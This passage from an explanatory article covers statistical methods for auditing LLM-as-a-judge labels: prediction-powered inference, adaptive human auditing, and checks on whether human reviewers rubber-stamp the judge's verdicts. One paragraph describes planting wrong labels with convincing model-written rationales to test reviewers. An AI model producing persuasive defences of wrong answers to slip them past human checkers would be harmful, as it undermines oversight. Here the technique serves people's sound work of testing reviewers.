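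Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_i - Y_i\big),$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's average over all the AI-only items, $m$ is the number of items with human labels, and $\hat Y_i$ and $Y_i$ are the judge's label and the human label for item $i$. However biased the judge is, the estimate is right on average, provided the human sample is random and the human labels are correct.

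Its variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - (p-\theta)^2}{m},$$

where $n$ is the number of AI-only items, $p$ and $\theta$ are the true averages of the judge's labels and the human ones, and $d$ is how often the two disagree. If they disagree on 10% of items in the chatbot example, the margin of error is about 2.7 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.4 points, and matching 2.7 without the judge would take about 1,270 of them. The advantage disappears if the judge is poor. When a comparison is nearly even and $d$ is above about 25%, this formula is less precise than ignoring the judge.

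The method corrects an average but does not identify which labels are wrong. A developer can use it to decide whether the new chatbot is better, but it does not make the judge's 100,000 labels more accurate as training data.

It also requires a random sample, but many companies have only a record of outputs that someone approved. For such cases, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, match the approved outputs to similar unchecked ones and use the matches to adjust a biased judge without retraining it. They report that the adjusted judge agrees more with people and is less influenced by presentation, such as length.

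### Audits that adapt as labels arrive

A random audit spends as much effort on easy pairs as on difficult ones. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, published a method in November 2026 that chooses how likely each item is to get a human label. A model first predicts the human label from the judges' scores. If the prediction is $m$, the human label is $Y$ and the chance of an audit is $\pi$, a simple version of the method records

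$$m + \frac{R}{\pi}(Y - m),$$

where $R$ is 1 if a person checks the item and 0 otherwise. Take an item with a prediction of 0.8, a human label of 0 and a one-in-four chance of an audit. Without an audit the method records 0.8, and with one it records $0.8 - 0.8/0.25 = -2.4$. The average is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times (-2.4) = 0$, which is the human label. This works for any prediction, however bad, as long as every item has some chance of an audit and the developer knows what that chance was.

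Gao and colleagues show that the best probability of auditing an item is proportional to how unpredictable its human label is. This differs from how much the judges disagree, since several judges may agree about a poem that divides people evenly. In their simulations, auditing where the judges disagreed was markedly worse than auditing uniformly, while auditing where the judges were unsure was about as good. The learned rule needed about 10% fewer human labels than uniform auditing. Disagreement between judges may still help find individual mistakes, but it is a poor way to choose which items to audit when estimating an average.

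The method also lets developers check the result after every label and stop once the estimate is precise enough. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee if they do that, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. Gao and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often a DeepSeek model agreed with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The true figure was about 62%. The method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

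Being able to stop at any time requires more human labels. A developer who fixed the sample size in advance would need only about 360 random human labels, and no AI judges, for an interval of the same width. A simple random sample is probably better for a single audit, while the adaptive method makes more sense for a company that monitors its labels continuously.

### When review stops working

Reviewers who almost never overturn a verdict may have an excellent judge, or they may have stopped reading carefully. A blind audit, in which people label random pairs without seeing the verdicts, helps to tell which. If the auditors disagree with the judge on 10% of pairs but the reviewers overturn only 2%, the reviewers are probably accepting most of the judge's mistakes. The same comparison works for individual reviewers. If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, a reviewer who catches just half of the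 mistakes has only a 0.6% chance of overturning none in 100.

Developers can also test reviewers by planting labels that they know are wrong. These labels should have convincing rationales, since obvious mistakes would make the reviewers seem more accurate than they are. Developers can produce such rationales with Con-J's hints, which prompt a model to defend whichever answer the developer names. Some planted labels should be right, to identify reviewers who overturn labels too readily.

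A blind audit can't reveal mistakes that the judge and the reviewers share. Suppose the judge is wrong on 10% of pairs, and the reviewers make the same mistake on 70% of those pairs because they also favour longer answers. If the reviewers make no other mistakes, the audit will show 3% disagreement, and the labels will look much more accurate than they are. Prediction-powered inference and adaptive auditing have the same weakness, since both treat human labels as correct. Gao and colleagues' estimates stayed valid when all the judges were wrong together on about 8% of simulated items, but the simulated people never shared those mistakes.

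Finding mistakes that people and the judge share requires a more reliable source of truth, such as problems with known answers or experts with time and search tools. To test for influences like length, developers can edit responses and see whether people's choices change along with the judge's.

Benchmark accuracy is also a poor way to detect bad labels. In Wu's experiment with reversed labels, a reward model's accuracy barely fell at first as its training labels got worse. A company's own test set is even less reliable if the same judge and reviewers labeled both it and the training data, because their shared mistakes then count as correct. Public benchmarks can mislead too, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that as reward models improved from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, their scores on newer tests did not consistently rise.

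Repeated blind audits are a more direct check, but they have to be large enough to detect small changes. With 860 pairs in each audit, the difference between two audits has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a rise in disagreement from 10% to 12% could easily go unnoticed. Audits of about 3,500 pairs each would reduce that margin to 1.4 points. Repeating some pairs in every audit would also show whether the reviewers' standards had changed.
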